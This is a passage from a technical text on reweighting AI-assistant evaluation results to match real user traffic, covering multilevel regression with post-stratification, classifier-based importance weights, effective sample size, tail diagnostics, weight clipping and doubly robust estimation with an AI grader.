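Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is designed for cells that contain too few test items to give a usable failure rate. The developer first fits a regression that predicts the chance of failure, p̂ⱼ, in each cell j from its characteristics. The developer then averages these predictions according to Nⱼ, the number of conversations in each cell in actual use:

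estimate of R_P = Σ Nⱼ · p̂ⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

The regression is multilevel because it treats the effects of, say, 20 languages as draws from a common distribution. The fewer test conversations a language has, the more its estimate is pulled away from its own data and toward the average. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* calls this partial pooling.

Suppose one cell within group C has five test conversations and one failure. Post-stratification would use a failure rate of 20% for that cell. A simple form of pooling adds 50 hypothetical conversations that fail at group C's overall rate of 8%, which gives (1 + 4)/(5 + 50), or 9.1%. MRP uses the data to estimate how strongly to pull cells towards the average.

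*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima et al., 2026) compared MRP with raking on three existing surveys. One survey asked 4,364 married women on Twitter whether they had kept their surnames, and 46% said they had. Adjusting the sample to match the US population by age, education, state and decade of marriage lowered the estimate to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. The two adjusted estimates were much closer to each other than to the original 46%. In a survey about the 2020 presidential election, both methods gave the same figure, 52.2%.

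The researchers used national polls from 2004 to estimate support for same-sex marriage in California. The unadjusted figure was 33%, raking gave 34.5% and MRP gave 45.7%. Raking adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and race, but MRP also used the respondent's state, so at least part of the 11-point gap between them comes from the choice of variables rather than the method. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of survey adjustment, also reports evidence that the choice of variables matters more than the choice of model.

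Anyone who weights can also use several of these variables, so MRP is worth its additional complexity mainly when cells are sparse. One set of survey weights works for every outcome, while MRP needs a new regression for each type of failure. MRP is also harder to inspect. Giordano and colleagues developed a way to calculate how much each response influences an MRP estimate, and found that many other states had a negative influence in the California analysis. Slightly higher support in one of those states would have lowered the estimate for California. There is little general theory for choosing between MRP and weighting, because formal comparisons remain limited (*Post-stratified importance sampling*, 2026).

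### Density ratios from a classifier

The classifier from the previous section, which learns to tell test items from traffic, can also produce weights. This time the developer needs its probabilities rather than its accuracy. Let c(x) be the probability that an input x comes from traffic, and let n_Q and n_P be the numbers of test items and traffic items in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of traffic are

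c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = (n_P · P(x)) / (n_Q · Q(x))

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (n_Q / n_P)

With equal numbers of traffic and evaluation items, an ideal classifier that sees only the group gives a conversation from group C a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83.3%, of coming from traffic. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5, as before. With three times as many traffic items as evaluation items, the odds rise to 15 to 1, and the last factor, now 1/3, brings the weight back to 5. The probabilities have to be accurate, because an overconfident classifier that output 95% in the balanced case would give a weight of 19.

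The advantage is that x can include the full text of a prompt, or its embedding, instead of a few categories. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weights individual prompts to predict a language model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. It fits a separate neural model to each set of prompts and compares the probabilities the two models assign. Chen and colleagues warn that estimating two distributions separately can work poorly when inputs have many dimensions, which is why most methods estimate the ratio directly.

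If the classifier relies on a difference unrelated to failure, such as users leaving out full stops more often, the few test prompts without full stops will get very large weights. Sarig and colleagues' software drops features that don't help predict who is in the sample, but the researcher still has to remove features unrelated to the outcome.

Chen and colleagues' solution is to weight on a small number of yes-or-no features, called slices, that the developer expects to matter. They compared this with classifier weights on several tasks and measured how far each estimate was from the model's true accuracy on the target data:

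| Task | Error without weights | Error with classifier weights | Error with slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying face photos, more of them blurry than in the test | 1.74 points | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments, with a different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Judging how two sentences relate, three possible answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same task, two possible answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

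The photo and comment tasks favour weighting, because the researchers created the shifts by changing the shares of known categories. The sentence tasks are closer to a developer's situation, because the two collections differed in many ways that nobody had fully listed. Weighting by slices removed about half of the error on these tasks, and in the last row the classifier weights were worse than no weights.

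### Causes of failure that the weights leave out

After weighting by group, any remaining error comes from differences within the groups. If h_P(g) and h_Q(g) are group g's failure rates in use and in the test, and sampling error is set aside, then

R_P − weighted estimate = Σ P(g) · (h_P(g) − h_Q(g))

Suppose the assistant's failure rate in group C depends on experience, at 20% for beginners and 5% for experienced users. Beginners account for a fifth of group C's conversations in the test, which gives the same 8% failure rate as before. In actual use they account for half, so the group's rate is 12.5%. The weighted estimate is still 3.45%, but the true rate is 4.6%, about 1.1 points higher. Covariate shift holds if x includes both group and experience, but not if it includes only group.

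An omitted characteristic causes this error only if it is related to failure and its share within groups differs between the test sample and the users. The developer should therefore choose variables based on why the system fails, rather than defaulting to the demographics the census publishes.

The choice of slices can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues estimated models' accuracy on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence reuses the other's words but often doesn't follow from it. Their test data combined an ordinary collection with 1% of HANS. When they weighted on word overlap alone, their estimates were off by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a slice based on the classifier's weights reduced it to 0.6. The researchers knew how the collections differed before they wrote the slices, so a developer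 facing unfamiliar traffic may not find the right ones as easily.

Some differences within a cell are hard to record. Truong and colleagues rewrote questions in the styles of invented people but kept the information requested the same, so the rewritten questions would fall in the same cell as the originals under any division by topic or difficulty. Yet most of the styles led to worse results than standard American English, and some did badly with every model tested. A language model produced the styles, so they may not resemble how real people write. The result still shows why a paid tester and an ordinary user with the same question can get answers of different quality.

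### Out-of-date shares and missing groups

Weights reproduce the population described by the target shares, even if the mix of users has since changed. If ten percentage points of the invented assistant's use move from group A to group C, the true failure rate rises from 3.45% to 4.15%, but the old weights still give 3.45%. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in users' prompts were associated with worse performance after deployment. Although this is only a correlation, it gives developers a reason to recalculate the shares from recent traffic whenever they publish a rate.

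If the test had contained only groups A and B, weighting software would typically rescale their shares to add up to 100%, perhaps without a warning, and report the same 1.93% as a developer whose logs miss group C. MRP would produce a prediction for an empty cell, but the prediction would rest entirely on the assumption that the missing users resemble others with similar characteristics. (A later section explains how to bound the failure rate when a group is missing.)

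### What weighting on user attributes can reproduce

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines these limits for models that make predictions from tables of data. Its main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. The service doesn't learn whether the predictions were right until weeks later, so it needs to estimate the model's current performance from older data with known outcomes.

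Weighting older data by attributes such as age and country gives it the current mix of those attributes, but everything else keeps the relationship to them that it had in the older data. If the service gains more young subscribers, the weighted data will contain more of them. If subscribers of the same age and country start listening less, the weighted data will still show the old listening habits. Similarly, an AI developer who weights by country and subscription plan can account for growth in India but not for existing Indian users who begin to ask for medical advice. Also weighting by conversation topic would capture that change, as long as the assistant handles these users' medical questions as well as it handled those in the test.

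The apparent change may also come from faulty data. Leest and colleagues simulated a failure that recorded zero listening activity for a random half of subscribers. Real inactivity predicts that people will leave, but most of these subscribers were still active. Weighting gave more weight to truly inactive subscribers in the older data and so reproduced a change that had never happened. The table shows the average error in the estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

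| What changed | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| More subscribers with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Faulty activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Weighting almost eliminated the error when the population had changed, but nearly doubled it when only the records had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore weight only on variables that the fault has not affected, and recreate the fault separately in the older data. In tests on the streaming data with missing values, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary weighting and 13.5 for no adjustment.

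Even the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in one week of the streaming example, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish the cause. They also simulated the faults. In the main experiments, they assumed that engineers had identified every fault, which will often be untrue in practice.

Chat logs can have similar faults. If an app update stops sending users' language settings and the log records "English" by default, the share of English speakers will appear to jump, and the developer will give their test conversations too much weight. When a group's share jumps overnight, it is worth checking for a change in the logging before adjusting the weights.

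### Checking the weights

The developer can check the weights using a characteristic that was not used to calculate them. If the characteristic is more or less common in the weighted test than in actual use, the weights have missed a difference between the two. Suppose beginners account for 10% of conversations in groups A and B, in both the test and actual use. In the example where the test underrepresents beginners in group C, they make up 12.5% of the weighted test but 20% of actual use.

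To compare such gaps across characteristics, Sarig and colleagues divide each gap by the characteristic's standard deviation in the target population. For beginners, this gives 0.075/0.4, or about 0.19. They recommend comparing this figure with its value before weighting, since an increase means the weights have made the sample less representative on that characteristic.

Combinations of characteristics need checking too. In the surname survey, MRP balanced each characteristic well but not the combination of a recent marriage and a postgraduate education. Raking balanced that combination, although the researchers had not specified it as a target. In the same-sex marriage analysis, MRP left several age and education levels further from the target than they were without adjustment.

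A failed balance check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Giordano and colleagues checked the surname model's predictions for the unbalanced combination and found an average error of only 0.2 percentage points. Adding the combination to the model improved the balance but barely changed the estimate. They also show that a correctly specified MRP model can fail to balance its own variables.

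Passing the balance check doesn't prove that the estimate is right either. The check compares users' characteristics, not failure rates, so it can't detect whether the assistant fails more often in use than in the test for users with the same characteristics. To detect that, the developer needs to compare the weighted test results with a rate already known from use, such as how often the assistant refuses a request. If the weighted test predicts refusals in 4% of conversations and the logs show 7%, something is wrong with the weights, the test conditions or how the developer counted refusals. Zou's online panel would probably fail this kind of check, since its share of Gemini users was far above Pew's even after weighting.

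Agreement on refusals is weak evidence about failures with other causes, such as bad medical advice. The most relevant known rate comes from scoring a random sample of actual conversations for the failure in question. In the example with beginners, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 92 failures, while the weighted test predicts 69. A developer who finds such a gap can look for the missing characteristic and add it to the weights. But a developer who keeps adding characteristics until the two rates agree needs a fresh sample to test the new weights, because they were adjusted to match the first one.

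## How importance weights inflate variance

Weighting gave the right failure rate for the invented assistant but made the estimate less precise. One extra failure among the 500 test conversations from group C raises the weighted rate by 0.05 percentage points, ten times as much as one extra failure in group A. The weighted rate therefore depends heavily on chance in a small part of the test.

### Kish's effective sample size

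The usual measure of the loss is named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose the test results yᵢ are independent and all have the same variance, σ². The weighted average Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has the variance

σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance for a simple random sample, gives

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Equal weights give n_eff = n, and if one weight is far larger than all the others, n_eff is close to 1. In the invented assistant's sample, 8,000 conversations have a weight of 0.5, 1,500 have a weight of 2.33 and 500 have a weight of 5. The weights of all the conversations add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to 8,000 × 0.25 + 1,500 × 5.44 + 500 × 25, or about 22,667. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 22,667, so the 10,000 conversations count as about 4,412 equally weighted ones.

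This figure also measures how far apart P and Q are. The average weight under Q is 1, so for a large test n_eff is close to n / E_Q[w²]. The denominator can be rewritten as

E_Q[w²] = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) = 1 + χ²(P‖Q), where χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

The last expression is the chi-square divergence. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, states the same result using a related measure, the Rényi divergence. In the invented example, the sum is 0.20 + 0.82 + 1.25 = 2.27, and dividing 10,000 by it gives 4,412 again. Group C makes up only 5% of the test but contributes more than half of the sum, because the formula divides by Q.

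### Precision for a particular kind of failure

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same answer for every outcome. It assumes that results vary equally at every weight, which is untrue for the invented assistant. A result from a group with failure rate h has the variance h(1 − h), which is 0.0099 in group A and 0.0736 in group C. The weighted estimate adds up each group's measured failure rate times its share of use, and its variance is

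Σ P(g)² · h(g)(1 − h(g)) / n(g)

where n(g) is the number of test conversations from group g.

| Group | Share of use | Failure rate | Test conversations | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% | 8,000 | 2% |
| B | 35% | 3% | 1,500 | 20% |
| C | 25% | 8% | 500 | 78% |

The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 4.1%. A random sample of only about 2,829 actual conversations would be as precise. For this outcome, the effective sample size is much smaller than Kish's estimate of 4,412 because failures are more common where the weights are large. If the failure rates were reversed, with 8% in group A and 1% in group C, the same weights would give an effective sample size of about 8,450.

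When every conversation has its own weight, the variance can't be added up group by group. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) recommends a variance estimate that works for any set of weights. Each conversation's weight is divided by the total weight and squared, then multiplied by the squared distance between that conversation's result and the weighted average. The estimate is the sum of these products. For the invented assistant, the square root of this sum gives a standard error of 0.35 points, almost the same as before.

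When failures are rare, a quicker check is to apply Kish's formula to the failures alone. The 165 failures have weights that sum to 345 and squared weights that sum to 1,265, so they are equivalent to 345²/1,265, or about 94, equally weighted failures. The relative standard error is then roughly 1/√94, or 10%.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, found evidence that such local figures matter more than the global one. They studied question-answering systems that can decline questions but must answer a minimum share of users' questions and keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. In 640 simulated settings, the number of scored examples needed to certify that a system met both requirements had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the variability of the weights among accepted questions, but only 0.03 with the global effective sample size. The questions a system declines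 do not affect the error rate among its answers, however extreme their weights are.

The researchers limit this finding to the first family of simulations. In a second family, the correlation was only 0.50, partly because a quarter of the settings reached the largest sample size they allowed. But the arithmetic above points to the same conclusion, and the local figure takes no extra work to compute.

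The interval of 2.8% to 4.1% also assumes that the developer knows the shares of actual use exactly. If the developer estimated those shares from a random sample of 400 real conversations, the standard error would rise from 0.34 to about 0.37 percentage points.

### How the loss grows with more features

Three groups cost the invented test more than half of its effective size. Weighting on many features at once can cost nearly all of it. Suppose each conversation has d independent features that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature averages 0 in the test and δ in actual use. For a single feature with the value x, the weight is

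w = exp(δx − δ²/2)

Squaring this and averaging over the test distribution gives exp(δ²). Independent features multiply, so for all d of them

E_Q[w²] = exp(dδ²)

With δ = 0.5, a single feature raises the variance by only 28%, but ten features multiply it by about 12 and fifty by about 268,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 820 with ten features and, by the same formula, 0.04 with fifty. The shift in any single feature looks small, since even the best classifier using that feature alone would distinguish test conversations from traffic with only 60% accuracy. With all fifty features, its accuracy would be 96%.

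*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem also arises with distributions that are not normal. The paper studies comparisons between treated and untreated people, but its mathematics applies equally to test and traffic. Its condition, strict overlap, requires that for every possible input, the probability of belonging to one of the two groups stays between η and 1 − η. With equal numbers of test and traffic items and η = 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9.

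This condition on individual inputs also limits how much the two populations can differ overall. No classifier can separate them with more than 90% accuracy, however many features it uses. If the features are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, the populations' means differ by at most 2.67/√d on average across d features. With 50 features the limit is 0.38 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.5 in every feature would require weights outside that range. With 768 features, a plausible length for a text embedding, the limit is below 0.10.

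This limit does not apply to highly correlated features, because each adds little new information. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that overlap in a few features is enough if those features fully determine how the two populations differ. This is a reason to weight on a few known causes, as Chen and colleagues do with their slices, rather than on a full embedding.

A difference in spread between the test and actual use can be worse than a difference in averages. Cortes and colleagues consider a normally distributed feature and show that the weights have finite variance only if the feature's standard deviation in the test is more than about 71% of its standard deviation in use. If the feature is ten times as spread out in use as in the test, a few extreme test items dominate the others. Reweighting is therefore safer when test items vary more than users' prompts than when they vary less.

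Weights with no upper limit can be harmless. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread and means only 0.05 apart. The weight grows without limit far from the centre, but inputs there are extremely rare under both distributions. By the formula above, E_Q[w²] is only 1.0025, so weighting adds very little variance.

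### Bounds on the error and the sample size

Cortes and colleagues proved limits on the error that hold for any sample size and do not rely on the weighted average being roughly normal. The simplest uses only the largest possible weight, M. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

M · √(ln(40) / 2n)

of the true rate. For the invented assistant, M is 5 and the limit is 6.8 percentage points, which is useless for a failure rate of 3.45%. They get a tighter upper limit from the average squared weight:

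R_P ≤ estimate + 2M · ln(20)/(3n) + √(2 · E_Q[w²] · ln(20)/n)

This puts the assistant's failure rate below 7.2% with 95% confidence. The last term allows for a system that fails on every input, so it is too pessimistic when failures are rare. A version of their theorem that accounts for the failure rate lowers the limit to 4.7%. The normal approximation gives an upper limit of 4.0% at the same confidence, so avoiding the approximation raises the limit by 0.7 points. All of these bounds assume that the weights are exactly right.

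They also proved a lower limit on the error. If the systems include one that always fails, then with some fixed probability the estimate for at least one system is off by at least √(χ²/4n), where χ² is the chi-square divergence. That is 0.56 points in the invented example. The chi-square divergence therefore affects how accurate the method can be, as well as how much accuracy anyone can prove for it.

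Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked a different question: how large must a sample be before the estimate is likely to be close at all? Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

L = Σ P(x) · ln w(x)

which is the average logarithm of the weight among users' inputs. They showed that a sample of roughly e^L is both necessary and sufficient when the log weights of users' inputs stay close to L. A typical input from a user is then about e^L times as common in use as in the test. The evaluator needs about e^L test items to come across inputs of that kind, and with far fewer, the test consists almost entirely of inputs that users rarely send.

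For the fifty shifted features, L is dδ²/2 = 6.25, so e^L is about 520, whereas the average squared weight suggested that 268,000 conversations would be worth only one. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to rare, enormous weights, which dominate an average of squares but are dampened by taking logarithms. Most samples contain none of these weights and do better than the variance implies. The paper also notes that e^L never exceeds E_Q[w²], but the gap between them has no limit.

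The figure of 520 is only a rough guide. If s is the typical spread of the log weights around L, Chatterjee and Diaconis place the required sample between about e^(L−s) and e^(L+s), up to constants multiplying s. Here s is 3.5, so even ignoring those constants, the required sample could be 34 times smaller or larger. The result also doesn't guarantee a narrow interval. One term in the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many test items. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds for practitioners.

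Failures are rare, and an error of one percentage point matters little for a rate of 50% but a great deal for a rate of 1%. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a version of the theorem for this case, in which the estimate must be close to the truth in relative terms. L then becomes

ln(1/R_P) + the average of ln w among failures in actual use

For the invented assistant this comes to 4.48, which gives a threshold of about 88 test conversations. A random sample from actual use would have a threshold of 1/R_P, or 29, so weighting triples it. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem is more precise than the threshold alone, because its guarantee also depends on how often the log weights of failures are far above their average. Reaching 88 conversations would only make the assistant's estimate unlikely to be badly wrong. A relative standard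 error of 10% requires the full 10,000.

### Why the diagnostics can reassure falsely

An evaluator calculates the effective sample size and the standard error from the weights of the cases in the test sample. If the sample is missing the cases with the largest weights, the calculated effective sample size will be too large and the standard error too small.

Suppose that, in addition to groups A, B and C, some users paste in an entire medical record and ask what it means. These conversations make up 10% of use, but each time the test samples a conversation, it has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing one, so each should have a weight of 2,000. The assistant fails in half of them. The other conversations are as before, so the true failure rate is now 8.1%.

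A test of 10,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no medical records. In that case, the developer gets the same result as before: a failure rate of 3.45%, an interval of 2.8% to 4.1% and an effective sample size of 4,412. There is a 30% chance that the test contains exactly one, which reduces the effective sample size to 30. The estimate then rises to about 21% if the assistant failed in that conversation and falls to about 2.8% if it did not. The true effective sample size, n / E_Q[w²], is about 50. The test with no medical records therefore gives the result that looks most trustworthy, even though it has no information about a tenth of actual use.

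The total variation distance is also a poor warning sign, since the medical records raise it only from 0.40 to 0.44. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived minimum sample sizes from several such distances. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences gave sharper results than total variation. Total variation treats P and Q symmetrically, so it does not distinguish a type of input missing from the test from one missing from use.

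The average of the raw weights can show that the test is missing part of the population. Correct weights should average about 1, but without any medical records they average about 0.9, because nothing in the test represents the missing tenth. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this shortfall to prove that smaller samples fail. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the shortfall, so checking the average first is useful.

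Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that the estimated variance cannot serve as a general test of whether a sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every P and Q, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so the test must sometimes pass before the sample is large enough. The theorem is mainly of conceptual value, because the sample size it refers to can be up to about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1.

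Their simulation is closer to practice. It amounts to describing each input by 100 yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of test inputs and 70% of inputs in use. The required sample size by their formula is about 3,700, give or take a factor of 50. They increased the sample from one draw to a million and found that the estimated standard error was generally misleading, often making the estimate look settled when it was not.

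Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend looking at the largest weight's share of the total instead. If this share, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%, the evaluator accepts the sample as large enough. In the simulation, this check correctly flagged the samples that were too small. But the invented test passes the check even though it has no medical records, because its largest share is about 0.05%. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which half of the target distribution lies on a single point that the sample will almost certainly miss.

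### The Pareto tail diagnostic

Vehtari and colleagues try to infer something about the missing weights from the largest weights in the sample. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the upper tail of a distribution, to those largest weights, 300 of them in a test of 10,000. The curve's shape parameter, k, describes how quickly large weights become rare. If k is 0.5, weights ten times as large are about a hundred times as rare. If k is 1, they are only ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of weights adds about as much to the total as the range below it, and the average does not converge as the sample grows.

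The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 0.5. An earlier version of the paper by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) gives a practical scale for the estimate, k̂. Below about one third, weighting is very stable. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it can still work if the evaluator smooths the largest weights. Above 0.7, the estimate improves too slowly to be practical and its stated error is unreliable. The 2024 version uses a stricter limit for samples below about 2,000:

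k̂ < 1 − 1/log₁₀(n)

This is 0.63 for 500 test items and 0.5 for 100.

The k̂ diagnostic is more useful than asking whether the variance is finite. Weights with an upper limit always have finite variance in theory, but with many features that limit can be so high that the estimate behaves as if the variance were infinite. In simulations, k̂ detected this problem. Vehtari and colleagues also calculate k̂ for the weight multiplied by the outcome, which in an AI evaluation means examining the weights of the failed conversations. This uses the same local information as the effective number of failures.

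The method extrapolates by assuming that the weights have a Pareto-like tail, which Vehtari and colleagues call a working assumption that usually can't be verified. The assumption is reasonable for weights that vary smoothly, such as those from a classifier applied to embeddings. But it gives no information about an isolated cluster like the medical records, whose weight of 2,000 is far above the next highest. It also doesn't help with the three original groups, because the 300 largest weights are all exactly 5. To find a missing cluster, the developer has to look at traffic, for example by checking whether any common kind of real conversation has no close counterpart in the test.

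### Reducing the variance by accepting some bias

Most remedies make the weights more even, which lowers the variance but moves the estimate back towards the unweighted rate. The table shows the results of several remedies for the invented assistant with its three original groups. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. The last column shows the typical error for a test with only 500 conversations in the same proportions.

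| Weights | Estimate | Kish's effective size | Typical error with 10,000 conversations | Typical error with 500 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 3.45% | 4,412 | 0.34 points | 1.53 points |
| Capped at 4 | 3.21% | 4,968 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| Capped at 3 | 2.94% | 5,523 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Capped at 2 | 2.63% | 6,400 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| Groups B and C merged | 2.95% | 5,000 | 0.57 | 1.32 |
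| Square roots of the weights | 2.37% | 8,220 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| No weights | 1.65% | 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

**Clipping** replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 3, the weight of each group C conversation falls from 5 to 3. The weighted failures are then 40 + 105 + 120 = 265 and the weights add up to 9,000, which gives an estimated failure rate of 2.94%. This is half a percentage point below the true rate, because clipping reduces the influence of the group that the assistant fails most often. With 10,000 conversations, the bias outweighs the gain in precision for every cap in the table. With 500, random error is so large that a cap of 3 reduces the typical error from 1.53 to 1.31 points.

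The effective sample size rises with each tighter cap, even when the estimate is getting worse. A cap of 2 raises it to 6,400 and gives an interval of 2.2% to 3.1%, which excludes the true rate. A developer who chooses the cap with the best diagnostics will therefore accept too much bias. It is better to fix the cap before seeing the results and to report the unclipped estimate as well. If the estimate falls steadily as the cap tightens, as it does here, the clipped conversations contain many of the failures.

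Clipping makes more sense when the large weights are mistakes. In an experiment on training classifiers, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from estimation errors. The assistant's weight of 5 is real because it comes from known shares. A weight inflated by an overconfident classifier would be a better candidate for clipping.

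One standard rule caps weights at √n times the average weight. The cap rises with the sample size, so the bias eventually disappears. For 10,000 conversations the cap is 100, which doesn't affect the assistant's weights but would cut a medical record's weight from 2,000 to 100. Vehtari and colleagues found that this rule can still clip too much. They instead replace the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted Pareto curve, limited to the largest original weight. In one set of simulations, this always gave smaller errors than the raw weights, and smaller errors than the √n rule in all but one case. The smoothed estimate is still somewhat biased.

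**Coarser cells** give neighbouring groups the same weight. If the developer merges groups B and C, they make up 60% of use and 20% of the test, so every conversation in them gets a weight of 3. This biases the estimate because group C fails more often than group B and makes up a smaller share of the merged group in the test than in use. Merging groups with equal failure rates would not add bias. Cortes and colleagues automated a version of this merging by sorting items by weight, dividing them into bands and giving each item its band's average weight. In the same classifier experiment, the averaged weights approached the best result faster than the original weights did.

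**Raising the weights to a power** between 0 and 1 moves them all towards 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 removes them. For the invented assistant, taking square roots nearly doubles the effective sample size, but the resulting estimate of 2.37% is more than a percentage point too low. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study this method for fitting prediction models. They show that the best power can lie strictly between 0 and 1, and propose averaging models fitted with different powers instead of choosing one. If the prediction model has the correct form, it needs no weights, and their method gives a result close to the unweighted model. When estimating a failure rate, however, the unweighted average is wrong whenever the weights are related to failure.

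Normalising the weights by their sum, as in the previous section, usually adds the least bias. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry note that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the invented example, normalising adds no bias because the weights already add up to 10,000. But normalising doesn't stop a single item from dominating. If the test contains one medical conversation, that conversation still has 18% of the total weight after normalising.

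### Testing more where the weights are large

Collecting more test conversations from underrepresented groups reduces the variance without adding bias. If the developer adds 1,000 conversations from group C, that group's weight drops from 5 to 1.83, and the test estimates the failure rate as precisely as about 5,900 random conversations would, up from 2,829. The interval narrows to between 3.0% and 3.9%. Adding 1,000 conversations in the original proportions would raise the equivalent number of random conversations only to about 3,100. The new conversations must come from ordinary group C users, since recruiting only the easiest to reach would bring back the bias that weighting is meant to remove.

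A developer designing a test from scratch can reduce the variance further by choosing how many conversations to sample from each group. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the number from each group is proportional to P(g) · √(h(g)(1 − h(g))), the group's share of use times the standard deviation of its results. For the invented assistant, that is about 2,400 conversations from group A, 3,550 from group B and 4,050 from group C. These 10,000 weighted conversations give about the same precision as 11,900 random ones, so a test with unequal weights can be more precise than a random sample of the same size if the developer oversamples the groups where results vary most.

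This requires at least a rough idea of the failure rates, perhaps from a small pilot test or an earlier model. The best allocation also differs between kinds of failure. If group A has most of the factual errors and group C most of the unsafe medical advice, a test designed to measure unsafe medical advice will measure factual errors less precisely. When one test has to measure many kinds of failure, sampling groups in proportions close to those in actual use is safer.

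## Combining weights with predicted outcomes

Weighting relies on conversations that people have scored, and the developer of the hypothetical assistant has only 500 of those from group C. The developer may also have logs of 200,000 actual conversations that nobody has scored. Paying people to score them all would cost too much, but a language model can do it cheaply. The model will make mistakes, which the developer can estimate and correct using the human scores from the test.

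### The doubly robust estimator

Let ĥ(x) be the predicted probability that the assistant fails on x. The prediction can be the AI grader's own verdict or come from a regression that uses the verdict as one of its inputs. With N unscored conversations from actual use and n human-scored conversations from the test, the doubly robust estimator is

estimate = (1/N) Σ_use ĥ(x) + (1/n) Σ_test ŵ(x) · (y − ĥ(x))

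Here y is the human score, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ŵ is the estimated importance weight. The first term is the predicted failure rate in actual use. The second is the average prediction error on the test, weighted to match actual use.

To see why this works, set sampling error aside and subtract the true rate, R_P = Σ P(x) · h(x). Since P(x) = Q(x) · w(x), where w is the correct weight, everything can be written as an average over the test distribution:

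error = Σ Q(x) · (w(x) − ŵ(x)) · (ĥ(x) − h(x))

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) gives the same identity. The first bracket is zero for every input if the weights are right, and the second is zero if the predictions are right. So if either one is right, the estimate approaches the true rate as the samples grow, however wrong the other is. Like weighting, the estimator still relies on the assumptions of overlap and covariate shift.

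Suppose the grader is too harsh on group A and too lenient on group C. It predicts failure rates of 2%, 3% and 4% for groups A, B and C, when the true rates are 1%, 3% and 8%. The table combines either these predictions or the true rates with three sets of weights. In the out-of-date weights, the groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of use.

| Weights | Predictions | Average prediction in use | Correction from the test | Estimate |
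|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2.85% | +0.60 points | 3.45% |
| All equal to 1 | Right | 3.45% | 0 | 3.45% |
| Out of date | Wrong | 2.85% | +0.35 | 3.20% |
| All equal to 1 | Wrong | 2.85% | −0.60 | 2.25% |

The first two rows give the true rate. In the third row, the predictions and the weights are both wrong, but the estimate is still closer to the truth than the estimate from the predictions alone (2.85%) or the out-of-date weights alone (3.10%). In the last row, the correction makes the estimate worse. On the test, which is mostly group A, the grader predicts too many failures, so the unweighted correction subtracts 0.6 points. In actual use, the grader predicts too few, so the correction should have added 0.6 points.

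A good grader also makes the estimate more precise, because the large weights then multiply the grader's errors, which are rarer than failures. If the grader caught 80% of failures in every group and wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations without failures, the standard error with correct weights would fall from 0.34 to about 0.19 percentage points.

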